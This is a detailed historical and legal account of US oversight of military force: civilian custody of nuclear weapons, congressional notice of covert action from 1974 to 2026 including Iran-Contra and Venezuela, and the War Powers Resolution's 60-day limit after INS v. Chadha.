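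The commission still held a reserve at storage sites in the United States, and by 1966 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wanted to give that up too. The sites were on military installations, so the commission and the military were both paying staff to look after weapons in the same place. A transfer would remove 36 jobs and save the commission $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967. The missiles of the 1960s had also cut the time for a launch decision from hours to minutes, and it was impractical to station civilian custodians in missile silos.

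| Date | What the military held | Share of the stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Until spring 1950 | Weapons on short loan for training and maneuvers | None |
| Mid-1951 | Nine complete bombs out of 438 | About 2 percent |
| Early 1959 | All weapons distributed to the forces | About 82 percent |
| Fiscal 1966 | All but 1,800 weapons | About 94 percent |
| 1967 | All finished weapons | 100 percent |

Truman used the delivery clause, and Congress kept it in nearly the same words when it rewrote the law in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, so Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson could use it too. None of them had to break the 1946 rule or ask Congress to repeal it. Wainstein and colleagues concluded that the government had carefully established and rigidly defended civilian custody, then relaxed it "with surprising speed" as operational needs and the Soviet threat grew.

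### Eisenhower's advance authority

The 1946 Act dealt with who held nuclear weapons. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a page on the history website The President and the Bomb, notes that people often cite the Act as the only formal statutory basis for the president's launch authority, though it contains nothing about using the weapons. Truman based his claim that the decision was his alone on his position as commander in chief. While the commission had the bombs, its custody also enforced that claim, because the Air Force could not drop a bomb until the president told the commission to release it.

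In 1956 Eisenhower gave the military advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defense of the United States. The secretaries of defense and state approved standard rules of engagement, and American officials negotiated an interim agreement with Canada for flights over its territory. By the end of his presidency he had also issued secret instructions that let certain senior commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The public learned the details only decades later, when the government declassified the records.

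Eisenhower also sped up the transfer of weapons still in civilian custody after a practice alert in June 1955 exposed serious delays. Under a procedure he approved in April 1956, the commission's custodians had to hand over every finished weapon as soon as one of several senior commanders declared a defense emergency. The president did not have to approve the specific transfer. In 1960 the government tightened the procedure to require an order from the Joint Chiefs or someone above them.

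There was a serious argument for delegation, because Soviet bombers could have killed the president in the first minutes of a war, and a force that could not fire without him might have tempted the Soviet Union to try. But delegation also created the risk that an officer could start a nuclear war by mistake during a crisis. Congress had passed no law against delegating this authority, so it was up to Eisenhower to weigh these risks. In 1961 a review group under President Kennedy recommended that local commanders in Europe not use nuclear weapons, even in self-defense, without explicit authority from the president or someone he had delegated it to.

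### The Joint Committee and the coded locks

The 1946 Act also gave Congress a strong means of oversight, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Its nine senators and nine representatives could hold hearings, act on legislation and hire their own technical experts. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department, and the committee's report explained that the duty covered pending matters as well as final decisions. Congress also required atomic cooperation agreements with allies to be submitted to the committee 30 days before taking effect. In 1958 it lengthened the wait for military agreements to 60 days and let the two chambers block an agreement by a resolution that did not go to the president.

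These powers mattered most when American weapons began to reach allied forces. The 1954 Act prohibited foreign governments from possessing American atomic weapons. In December 1957, however, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles offered NATO a stockpile of warheads "under U.S. custody", which the United States would release to the alliance's commander if war came. According to the Department of Defense's history, the Act used terms such as "possession", "control" and "transfer", but not "custody". NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough control that it would take an act of force to get a weapon without authorization. Under that definition, an American bomb could be mounted on an allied plane with an allied pilot, as long as an American guarded it.

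By early 1960 NATO's supreme commander had authorized allied squadrons he considered capable to keep two aircraft each on 15-minute alert with American weapons on board. For some missiles, an American officer held one of the two launch keys and an allied officer held the other.

Members of the Joint Committee disagreed about when arming allied planes with American nuclear bombs broke the law. Senator Clinton Anderson, the chairman, thought that loading a bomb onto an allied plane gave the ally joint possession, so Congress would have to change the law first. Representative Chet Holifield saw a reasonable case that the United States kept possession while the plane was under guard on the ground. He argued that it lost possession once the plane took off, and that the president had no authority to allow that before hostilities began. The State and Defense Departments replied that the arrangements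 on the ground were lawful and that the president could let the planes take off when an attack was imminent.

In late 1960 Holifield led a subcommittee to inspect the weapons at NATO bases. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went along, later recalled a single young American soldier with a rifle guarding nuclear-armed German planes. In its report, the subcommittee accused the State and Defense Departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Act. Defense officials had assured Congress in 1958 that they would keep nuclear components separate from planes and missiles, and the alert forces contradicted that assurance. The Defense Department had also failed to tell the committee promptly about the supreme commander's January 1960 decision to put complete weapons on allied aircraft, and the committee learned of it only after the alerts had begun in July. The subcommittee proposed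 that Congress openly debate any change in the law that the alerts required, and that every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code.

The report reached Washington as the Kennedy administration was starting a review of nuclear policy in Europe. On April 10, 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 143, Kennedy approved more weapons for allied forces under American custody and ordered the commission to develop and produce permissive action links for them as soon as practicable. A memorandum that June set the policy for installing these locks. In October he required the Defense Department to get his approval in principle for any proposed program of nuclear cooperation with an ally.

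It is hard to say how much of this the committee caused, because Kennedy was already worried about control of the weapons and his officials were asking many of the same questions. But the Defense Department historians credit the committee's disclosures with prompting two of the memoranda, and suggest that its report may have struck "the decisive blow" against military control of the weapons. Officials might have kept the alert arrangements from Congress for years if its members had not had a legal right to information and the staff to check what they heard.

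In June 1965 Johnson was still ordering the Defense Department to fit the locks to weapons in continental Europe, starting with those on alert. The Navy's submarine missiles did not have them for decades. Because the requirement came from presidential memoranda, a later president could have changed it without a vote in Congress.

### What remains in law

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, mainly because one agency was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The commission's weapons work passed to a research agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy. The department still designs, builds and dismantles nuclear weapons, while the military holds the finished ones.

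Congress also abolished the Joint Committee in 1977 and repealed the sections of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* that had established it. Many members had come to see it as too close to the commission it was supposed to oversee, and other committees wanted its jurisdiction. The duty to inform Congress survived in a different form, and the Defense Department must now keep the responsible committees of each chamber "fully and currently informed" about the national security side of nuclear technology. None of those committees combines the Joint Committee's legislative power with its focus on a single subject.

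Under 42 USC 2121, the president may still direct the delivery of atomic weapons to the Defense Department, though the energy secretary now fills the role of the Atomic Energy Commission. The next section makes it a crime for anyone to possess or transfer an atomic weapon except as the law provides. The ban on giving complete weapons to allies also remains. Congress can still block a military cooperation agreement during the waiting period, but the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling on the legislative veto means it must do so by joint resolution, which the president can veto.

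### Whether custody worked

There is strong evidence that civilian custody failed. Congress wanted civilians to hold the bombs, but within 13 years the military held four out of five. Civilian custody had already become largely nominal before the weapons moved, as the handful of civilians at site Baker shows. The commission often helped the military gain control, because it needed the military's staff and later wanted to save money. The presidents who ordered the transfers faced real threats, but the law did not require them to show that a threat justified a particular transfer.

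The first argument that civilian custody succeeded is that it delayed military control of the weapons. It kept the military from holding complete bombs through the Berlin blockade and the first nine months of the Korean War, while the military trained about 1,500 specialists to look after them. The Atomic Energy Commission could also slow later transfers. In February 1961 its acting chairman, citing the erosion of civilian control, delayed carrying out Eisenhower's last distribution order so that Kennedy could review it. Kennedy approved most of the plan in May but held back further weapons for allied forces until his advisers had finished studying NATO strategy.

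It is uncertain how much the delay achieved. Truman was commander in chief throughout, and there is no evidence that a general with a bomb in 1948 would have used it without his order. Wainstein and colleagues blame tight civilian control for some of the military's ignorance about atomic weapons, which slowed its planning at a time when American strategy relied on the threat of using them. The United States had little ability to carry out that threat until after 1950.

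Civilian custody only partly explains the locks on nuclear weapons, known as permissive action links. Peter Feaver's *Guarding the guardians*, a 1992 book on nuclear custody, traces what he calls assertive control, in which civilians involve themselves directly in how the military handles its weapons, to the 1946 Act. The locks fit that description, and the commission's laboratories helped develop them. But the immediate pressure for them came from the Joint Committee, which had gone to Europe because of a dispute over foreign possession of the weapons.

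The president could transfer any number of weapons to his own forces with a signature, but the law barred him from giving a complete one to an ally. Eisenhower's officials therefore had to stretch the meaning of "custody" and defend their reading before a committee that could demand the facts. Anderson drafted a bill to permit joint possession, and the administration would have had to ask Congress to pass such a bill to end the argument over definitions.

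## Covert action and notice to Congress since 1974

From 1946 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a legal right to information about nuclear weapons, but Congress had no such right to information about covert action, meaning operations to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. When President Eisenhower had the CIA arrange the overthrow of Iran's government in 1953, no law required him to tell anyone in Congress. CIA directors spoke privately with a few senior members, many of whom preferred not to hear the details.

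Congress has written a detailed requirement to notify it of covert action, mainly in laws passed in 1974, 1980, 1991 and 2010. Each law followed a dispute about operations that most members had learned of late, often from the press.

### Hughes-Ryan and the first findings

In September 1973 Chile's military overthrew President Salvador Allende. The next April CIA director William Colby told a House subcommittee in closed session that the agency had worked against Allende's election in 1970. Representative Michael Harrington read the transcript and told the press what Colby had said. The uproar led some members to propose ending covert action altogether, according to *The Agency and the Hill*, a 2008 CIA history by the agency's former inspector general, L. Britt Snider. Congress instead passed a milder measure, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which President Ford signed in December 1974.

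The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 barred the CIA from spending money on a covert action until the president had personally found it important to national security. This determination became known as a finding. The president also had to give "timely" notice to the appropriate committees, which in practice were the armed services, appropriations and foreign affairs committees of each chamber. Before the amendment, the CIA had approved most operations itself. A Senate inquiry under Frank Church counted more than 900 major projects and several thousand smaller ones between 1961 and 1975, and nobody outside the agency had reviewed three-quarters of them.

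Congress soon used what it learned to end a covert action by denying it money, which it had never done before. In July 1975 Ford signed a finding to support two groups fighting a communist movement in Angola, and officials briefed the six committees. One of the senators they briefed, Dick Clark, traveled to Africa that August and learned that South Africa's apartheid government was supporting one of the two groups. In November Colby told Clark's committee in closed session that the United States was supplying arms, and his testimony leaked to the New York Times the next day. Clark then proposed a ban on spending for the operation, and Ford signed it into law in February 1976.

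The CIA thought the Hughes-Ryan Amendment involved too many people. After the Senate and House created intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, eight committees were entitled to notice of covert action. In 1978 the CIA's deputy director, Frank Carlucci, told the House Intelligence Committee that the amendment had left the agency's capacity for covert action "moribund". The two new committees agreed that the president could sign general findings for routine, low-risk work such as propaganda against communism, and specific ones for riskier operations. The committees could object to an operation but not veto it, so the Senate committee's chairman, Daniel Inouye, wanted to hear of each one "before irrevocable actions are taken".

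Notifying a wider circle had not produced much oversight either. A former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recalled short oral briefings for the chairman, the ranking member and one or two aides, none of whom could discuss them with anyone else on the committee.

### The 1980 law and the mined harbors

In April 1980 President Carter sent a military team to rescue American hostages in Iran without first telling any of the congressional committees. The mission failed. Most members accepted his reasons for not telling them. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, worried that the White House did not trust the committees, and suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* links this episode to the three-part arrangement that Congress later adopted in the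 Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980.

The two intelligence committees would normally learn of a covert action before it began. In extraordinary circumstances, the president could instead tell only eight congressional leaders, now known as the Gang of Eight. If he gave no prior notice at all, he had to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he had waited. The act did not define "timely". At Senator Howard Baker's urging, Congress also made clear that covert actions did not need its approval to start.

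The act's sponsors expected the committees to write procedures under which the eight leaders would decide when the full committees should learn of an operation. The committees' rules appear never to have included such procedures.

The ordinary form of notice failed first, in 1984. The CIA had armed and supervised the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, since 1981, and in early 1984 it helped to mine the country's harbors. Its director, William Casey, mentioned the mines to the Senate Intelligence Committee that March in a single sentence of a long briefing. Most members missed it and did not understand what had happened until the mining became public. Barry Goldwater, the committee's conservative Republican chairman, publicly denounced Casey for withholding information. Casey could reply that he had told them, since the law required him to keep the committees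 "fully and currently informed" but did not specify what a briefing had to contain. The committee then negotiated an informal agreement with him, known as the Casey Accords, on how he would report covert actions.

### The Boland Amendments and Iran-Contra

The House Intelligence Committee's chairman, Edward Boland, had already turned to funding bans. For fiscal 1983 Congress prohibited aid to the Contras for the purpose of overthrowing the government. The ban covered only aid given for that purpose, and officials said their only aim was to stop weapons flowing from Nicaragua to El Salvador. For fiscal 1984 Congress capped the aid at $24 million. After the mining, it cut off all money for the Contras' military operations in a law that President Reagan signed on October 12, 1984. *Executive Summary, Final Report of the Independent Counsel for Iran/Contra Matters* (Walsh, 1993) dates the end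 of the ban to October 1986.

Reagan told his staff to keep the Contras together "body and soul". The job went to the staff of the National Security Council, a White House advisory body, and mainly to Oliver North, a Marine officer. The Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) found that Reagan and his staff secretly raised $34 million from other countries, and that private donors gave $2.7 million. North delivered arms through a private company that had its own planes, ship and Swiss bank accounts. No presidential finding authorized the operation, and Congress received no notice of it.

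The ban applied to the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities". Reagan's defenders argued that the council's staff was not such an agency and that the money did not come from Congress. The committees' majority said the scheme evaded the letter and spirit of the ban. The Republican minority also made a constitutional argument. Raul (1987), in *Declassification of Report/House Minority*, summarized it for the White House counsel as a claim that Supreme Court precedents protected many of the central actions.

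The arms sales to Iran began separately. In the summer of 1985 Reagan let Israel sell American-made missiles to Iran in the hope that Iran would secure the release of American hostages in Lebanon. Israel delivered 504 anti-tank missiles in August and September, and one hostage was released. It sent 18 anti-aircraft missiles in November. Reagan had not signed a finding before any of these shipments. In early December he signed one meant to authorize the November shipment retroactively, and a year later his national security adviser, John Poindexter, destroyed that finding.

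On January 17, 1986, Reagan signed a finding that allowed the United States to ship missiles directly to Iran. In it, he directed Casey not to inform Congress until the president decided otherwise. Several months later, Casey signed an addendum to his 1984 accords, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). He promised the Senate committee prior notice whenever an operation was to supply significant military equipment for the first time. The committee still did not know about the missile shipments to Iran.

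The Lebanese magazine Ash Shiraa revealed the sales on November 3, 1986 (Levin Center, 2022). Later that month investigators found that North had spent part of the profits on the Contras. Congress had waited more than nine months for notice of the January finding, and more than a year for notice of the first shipments. In December the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the phrase "in a timely fashion" in the notice requirement left the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell Congress. On that reading, the delay had not broken the requirement.

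The secretaries of state and defense both opposed the arms sales to Iran, and the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair thought the intelligence committees would probably have opposed them too if President Reagan had given notice. Officials also misled members of Congress who asked direct questions. Oliver North told the House Intelligence Committee that he was neither raising money for the Contras nor advising them on military matters, and later admitted that such statements were false.

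The notice law set no penalty for violations, so prosecutors charged Iran-Contra officials with offenses such as lying to Congress and obstructing its inquiries. A federal appeals court overturned the convictions of North and Poindexter, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other officials in 1992.

### The 1991 rewrite

Congress's first attempt to fix the law failed when Bush refused to sign the bill in late 1990. He objected mainly to a clause under which a US request for a foreign government or private citizen to act covertly would itself have counted as a covert action. According to Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*, no president had vetoed an intelligence authorization bill before. Bush signed a nearly identical bill on August 14, 1991. Its main rules on findings, now in the U.S. Code section *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, respond closely to what Reagan's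 officials had done.

| What happened in 1985 and 1986 | Rule since 1991 |
|---|---|
| Reagan approved the first missile shipments without a signed finding | The president must put each finding in writing; in an emergency, he must record the decision at once and write the finding within 48 hours |
| He signed a finding to cover a past shipment | A finding cannot authorize something that has already happened |
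| White House staff ran the operations | A finding must name every agency that will fund the action or take a significant part |
| Businessmen and foreign governments supplied money and transport | A finding must state whether the president expects outside parties to fund the action or take a significant part |
| Officials bypassed the Boland ban | A finding cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or any statute |

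The 1991 act also extended the old funding ban to money from any source, so no agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding, even if the money did not come from Congress. The duty to keep the committees informed had fallen on the CIA's director and the heads of other agencies, and the act placed it on the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed*.

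The 1991 law kept the requirement that the president notify Congress "in a timely fashion" when he does not give notice beforehand. Some members had tried to require notice before every covert action, or within 48 hours in an emergency, and presidents had resisted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action*. President George H. W. Bush had written to the Senate Intelligence Committee that he expected to give notice within a few days when he could not give it beforehand, and that he would rely on his constitutional authority for any longer delay. The law's 48-hour limit applies only to putting the finding in writing, so it sets no deadline for telling Congress.

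### Limited notice after 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, George W. Bush's administration told only a few members of Congress about two of its most disputed programs. The CIA began using waterboarding and other harsh interrogation methods in August 2002 and told the leaders of the House and Senate intelligence committees that September. The full Senate Intelligence Committee learned of them in September 2006, a few hours before the president revealed the program in a speech.

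The National Security Agency began collecting some of Americans' international communications without warrants in October 2001. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned of the program in a briefing in July 2003. He could not consult his staff, so he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The New York Times revealed the surveillance in December 2005.

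The rule on limited notice also did not clearly cover the surveillance program, because it applies to covert action, and the legal definition of covert action excludes activities whose primary purpose is to collect intelligence. Committee leaders had nevertheless long accepted private briefings on sensitive collection, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to the notice rules, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). This practice is not in the statutes or the committees' own rules.

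Supporters of limited notice say it protects secrets while keeping some members informed. A leader who objects can go directly to the president, or use the budget process to withhold money. Critics reply that members cannot do this if they cannot take notes, ask a lawyer or talk to colleagues. A leader would have to tell a committee that a program exists before persuading it to cut the program's money.

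The House Intelligence Committee's version of the fiscal 2010 intelligence bill would have let the committees, rather than the president, decide when to restrict a briefing. In July 2009 the Obama administration threatened a veto, and the House accepted the Senate's more modest changes, which became law in October 2010. The president must now give written notice and, when he limits it, written reasons for doing so. He must tell the other committee members that he has briefed only the leaders, and give them a general description of the finding. Within 180 days he must either open the finding to both full committees or give the leaders fresh reasons for keeping it closed, and he can extend the restriction repeatedly in this way. The committees may also ask for the legal basis of an operation, and the president must keep a record of which members he told and when.

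### How notice works now

| Form of notice | Who receives it | When | What else the president must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Both intelligence committees | As soon as possible after approval and before the action starts | A signed copy of the finding for each chairman |
| Limited | The top two members of each intelligence committee, and the majority and minority leaders of each chamber (for the House majority, the Speaker) | Before the action starts | The signed copies, written reasons, a general description for other committee members, and the 180-day review |
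| None beforehand | Both intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion" | The signed copies and the reasons for the delay |

The president must report any significant change to an operation in the same way. To judge whether a new step is significant, he must consider such things as the risk to life, the cost, and the damage to foreign relations if the operation became public.

The CIA can start a covert action without new money from Congress by drawing on a reserve that Congress provides for contingencies. The agency generally has to ask Congress to refill the reserve each year, which gives the committees a chance to object to operations already under way. The U.S. Code expressly provides that starting a covert action does not require the committees' approval.

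### Traditional military activities

The 1991 law was the first to define covert action, and its definition excludes "traditional diplomatic or military activities or routine support to such activities". The law does not define traditional military activities, but the negotiators on the final bill explained that the term meant operations by military personnel, under a US military commander, that precede or accompany hostilities. The hostilities must be under way, or the president or defense secretary must have approved the activities or planning for the hostilities. The US role in the overall operation must be apparent, or the government must intend to acknowledge it publicly.

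An individual military activity can stay secret without a presidential finding. For example, soldiers who secretly enter a country to scout landing sites for an approved invasion need no finding, even if the government never admits that they were there. The CIA would need one to organize an uprising in the same country while hiding the US role.

The president can sometimes choose whether to run an operation as a covert action or as an ordinary military operation. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2022) lists the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a covert action, though special operations troops carried it out under a military chain of command. If President Obama had run the raid as an ordinary military operation, the covert action law would not have required him to sign a finding or tell the intelligence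 committees first.

| Activity | Who receives notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action by any agency | Intelligence committees | Before it starts, as a rule |
| Killing or capturing particular people outside a declared combat zone | Defense committees | In writing, within 48 hours afterwards |
| Counterterrorism operations in general | Defense committees | Monthly briefings |
| Secret preparation for possible later operations, under a fund of up to $15 million | Defense committees | Quarterly briefings |
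| Routine support to a military operation | Defense committees | Usually in briefings on the operation itself |

The defense committees are the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber. They receive most notices after the event, and none of the notices requires the president's signature. In 2018 Congress put secret military cyber operations in the same exempt category.

The line between covert action and traditional military activity is least clear in preparations for a conflict that may never happen. In 1990 the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that secretly recruiting foreigners to help a future American operation, or secretly swaying public opinion abroad, goes beyond routine support and needs a presidential finding. The Pentagon classes such work as "operational preparation of the environment", which it treats as a traditional military activity. In 2009 the House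 Intelligence Committee complained that the Pentagon had overused the label until the distinction was "all but meaningless", applying it to work with only the slightest link to a distant, theoretical operation. The committee repeated the complaint in 2016.

There are sound reasons for an exemption. Deception and secret reconnaissance are normal parts of war, and a commander could hardly ask the president for a finding before each operation. The defense committees also have their own staff and power over the Pentagon's budget, and a few of their members sit on the intelligence committees. But the two sets of committees may not be briefed on the same things. The House intelligence committee warned that when the Pentagon labels intelligence gathering as preparation for combat, neither set may examine it properly.

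### Venezuela, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 President Trump publicly confirmed that he had authorized CIA covert action in Venezuela. The military was already striking boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. Former officials told the Daily Herald that CIA officers worked in a Pentagon-led group that tracked the boats but did not choose targets.

By October 24 the administration had carried out ten strikes, killing at least 43 people. That day the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, wrote to the director of national intelligence. *Vice Chairman Warner, Ranking Member Himes Call for Transparency* (2025), from Warner's office, summarized the letter as saying that the failure to explain the intelligence agencies' part in the strikes clearly violated the duty to keep the committees informed. That duty covers all significant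 intelligence activities, so the Pentagon could not answer the complaint simply by calling the strikes military operations. Himes later told the Council on Foreign Relations that officials were not talking to the committees' leaders about Venezuela or the Caribbean at all.

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. The administration informed congressional leaders only after the attack had begun. In an interview transcribed in GoTranscript's *Presidential Actions and Congressional Oversight Debate*, Himes said that more than a day later he had heard only from a Pentagon staffer who had called the committee's staff. He also complained that Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, had been in regular contact with the administration, according to MEAWW's *Rep Jim Himes claims Trump ignored Congress in Venezuela operation*.

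Cotton argued that Congress does not expect a call each time the executive arrests someone under indictment, and that not notifying Congress had probably helped prevent leaks while the force waited four days for good weather before the Maduro raid. Warner answered, "This is a military operation" (Fox News, *Dems split on Maduro operation ahead of Rubio, Hegseth classified briefing*). The covert action law excludes both traditional law enforcement and traditional military activities, so either description leads to an exemption. Trump also announced the raid within hours, so he was not trying to hide the American role. The Democrats' stronger claims were that the president needed Congress's authorization to use force and that officials had misled them. Jim Himes's office (2026) stated that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had repeatedly told Congress that the administration did not intend to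 force regime change.

Even the eight leaders cannot always get the documents they ask for. In February, some of them asked to read an intelligence report behind a whistleblower's complaint, and officials replied that they could not provide an unredacted copy, according to Mark Warner's office (2026). In October, in a dispute under a different law, Democratic senators accused the administration of withholding a surveillance court's ruling on searches of Americans' data, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* (2026).

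### The case that notice works

A written finding records who made the decision. When the Church committee investigated plots to kill foreign leaders, it found no documents showing that Eisenhower or Kennedy had authorized them, although the CIA believed it was carrying out the wishes of the highest levels of government. By contrast, the January 1986 findings showed that Reagan had personally approved the arms sales to Iran. No finding covered the diversion of profits to the Contras, so he could deny knowing about it. Poindexter testified that he destroyed the December 1985 finding because its release would have embarrassed the president politically.

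A written finding also gives lawyers something to check. After Reagan signed an earlier finding on January 6, the CIA's general counsel warned that selling through Israel might violate the Arms Export Control Act. Reagan responded by signing the January 17 version, which changed the route and let the sales continue.

The committees have sometimes changed or stopped operations. Congress banned aid to the Angolan groups and the Contras, and later, under the first President Bush, put conditions on lethal aid to rebels in Angola. According to Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action*, whose author worked on that legislation, a senior official later credited the conditions with helping negotiations toward an election. Private pressure is harder to document than legislation, but in 1983 the administration reportedly dropped a plan against Suriname's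 military ruler after the intelligence committees objected.

The sceptics' main example is the CIA program to arm rebels in Syria. An article reposted by the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights found no evidence in memoirs or investigative reports that the committees had used their powers to stop or seriously change the program. Private objections might leave no public record, so this lack of evidence is weaker proof than it would be for an open program. Secrecy also makes it hard to confirm the successes that the committees' defenders claim.

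Presidents now generally accept that they must give notice, even when they resist particular demands. The Obama administration's 2009 veto threat was about who could restrict a briefing. According to a White House statement quoted by Roll Call, Rubio called all eight leaders before the American strikes on Iran in 2026 and reached seven. But those strikes were openly military, so the covert action law did not require the calls, and the administration had made none before the Maduro raid weeks earlier. For covert actions, the Congressional Research Service could not determine from the public record how often presidents had properly limited notice to the eight leaders, or whether they had always explained why.

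## The War Powers Resolution and the 60-day limit

The covert action law exempts traditional military activities, so a president who bombs another country openly needs no finding. Congress wrote a separate law for open uses of force, the War Powers Resolution of 1973. That July, members had learned that President Nixon had secretly bombed Cambodia for 14 months in 1969 and 1970, and that the military had falsified records to hide it. Nixon vetoed the resolution, and Congress overrode him on November 7. The law goes further than the notice rules for covert action by setting a deadline for the fighting to stop unless Congress votes to continue it.

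### What the law requires

The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending armed forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly about to start. If Congress has not declared war, he must then report in writing within 48 hours to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. He must explain why he acted, his legal authority for doing so, and how long he expects the involvement to last.

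Sixty days later, the President must end the use of force unless Congress has declared war, passed a specific authorization or extended the period by law. He can continue for up to 30 more days while withdrawing the troops if he certifies in writing that their safety requires it. The deadline also does not apply if Congress physically cannot meet because of an attack on the United States.

The War Powers Resolution was meant to close off two ways around the deadline. A bill that funds a war does not count as approval for it unless the bill expressly says it is an authorization under this law, and the same goes for treaties. The law also let Congress end a war sooner by ordering the president to withdraw at any time through a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but which does not go to the president for signature.

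### The report that starts the clock

The 48-hour rule covers three situations: sending forces into actual or imminent hostilities, sending forces equipped for combat into another country, and substantially enlarging a combat-equipped force already there. Only a report of the first situation, under Section 4(a)(1), starts the 60 days. If a president reports a bombing campaign without saying which situation applies, the start of the 60 days is open to argument.

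The 60 days run from the day the president submits a section 4(a)(1) report or the day he was required to submit one, whichever comes first. Not submitting that report should therefore not delay the limit, but the law does not say who can decide that a report was due. As a result, presidents now routinely tell Congress that they are reporting "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution and leave out the section number.

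From 1975 to mid-September 2012, presidents sent Congress 136 reports under the law, only one of which cited section 4(a)(1). President Ford sent that report in May 1975, after Marines had finished an operation to recover the crew of the Mayaguez, an American merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized. In 1983, Congress passed a law stating that the 60-day clock had started on August 29 for the Marines in Lebanon and authorizing them to stay for 18 months. President Reagan signed the law but did not accept that he had needed it.

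The Reiss Center on Law and Security at New York University studied four and a half decades of presidents' reports to Congress under the resolution. It found that presidents had mostly met their duty to report, although the information was often ambiguous and sometimes incomplete. As with covert action, the duty to tell Congress has worked much better than the limits attached to it.

### *INS v. Chadha* and the two-thirds problem

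Ten years after the law passed, a Supreme Court ruling in an immigration case took away Congress's quick way of ending a war. Jagdish Chadha, a foreign student, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation in 1974. Immigration law let either chamber of Congress cancel such a suspension by its own vote, and the House did so in December 1975.

In *INS v. Chadha*, decided on June 23, 1983, the Court held seven to two that the House could not do this. It reasoned that changing the rights or duties of people outside Congress is lawmaking, and that the Constitution requires both chambers to pass a law and present it to the president. The House had acted without the Senate or the president. A concurrent resolution does pass both chambers, but two weeks later the Court affirmed, without a full opinion, a lower-court ruling against a veto exercised that way. Justice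 Byron White, dissenting in *Chadha*, counted the War Powers Resolution among the nearly 200 laws whose legislative vetoes the decision put at risk.

Congress never repealed the concurrent resolution clause. govinfo's *War Powers Resolution* (2020), the government's compiled text, includes a note that the law has not been amended. Later in 1983, Congress gave the Senate a fast procedure for joint resolutions ordering the removal of forces. A joint resolution goes to the president, so nobody doubts that it binds him once enacted.

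The president can veto a measure to end a war, however, and an override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, so a president can continue the war with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives.

Congress has twice passed resolutions to limit military action, and Trump vetoed both. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019), the Senate first passed a resolution under the fast procedure in December 2018, to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen. The House did not act on it, but both chambers passed a new version the next spring. In early 2020, after a drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, both chambers voted to bar hostilities with Iran that Congress had not authorized.

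| Resolution | Senate vote | House vote | Veto | Senate vote to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | 54–46 | 247–175 | April 16, 2019 | 53–45 |
| Iran | 55–45 | 227–186 | May 6, 2020 | 49–44 |

Each override attempt won a majority but fell 13 votes short of the required two-thirds. Without the ruling in *Chadha*, the original House and Senate votes would have been enough.

Congress enacted the 60-day limit by statute, over a veto, and it takes effect without a further vote. It therefore does not have the defect that the Court found in *Chadha* in 1983. After that decision, the limit was the strongest part of the law, and much came to depend on whether a particular operation counted as "hostilities".

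### What counts as "hostilities"

The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". The House committee that drafted the law explained in 1973 that it had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because the new term was broader. The term was meant to cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired but there was "a clear and present danger of armed conflict".

Administrations have since read it much more narrowly. CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* reports that during the 1993 fighting in Somalia, President Clinton's officials argued that the law did not apply because the hostilities were not "sustained".

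**Kosovo, 1999.** Clinton could not use that argument for his next large operation. On March 24, 1999, NATO began a 78-day bombing campaign against Yugoslavia to stop its campaign against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Clinton reported to Congress on March 26 without citing section 4(a)(1). The House voted on the war on April 28 but took no clear position. It rejected a declaration of war by 427 to 2 and a withdrawal by 290 to 139, and a measure authorizing the air strikes failed on a 213 to 213 tie.

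In May Congress passed an emergency spending bill that paid for the campaign. The Justice Department later argued that by funding the war after it had begun, Congress had authorized it to continue past the 60th day. The 1973 law rules out that inference, but the department answered that one Congress cannot dictate how a later one expresses its approval. This is a respectable legal argument, but it means that the law's safeguard fails whenever Congress pays for troops who are already in combat, which it nearly always will.

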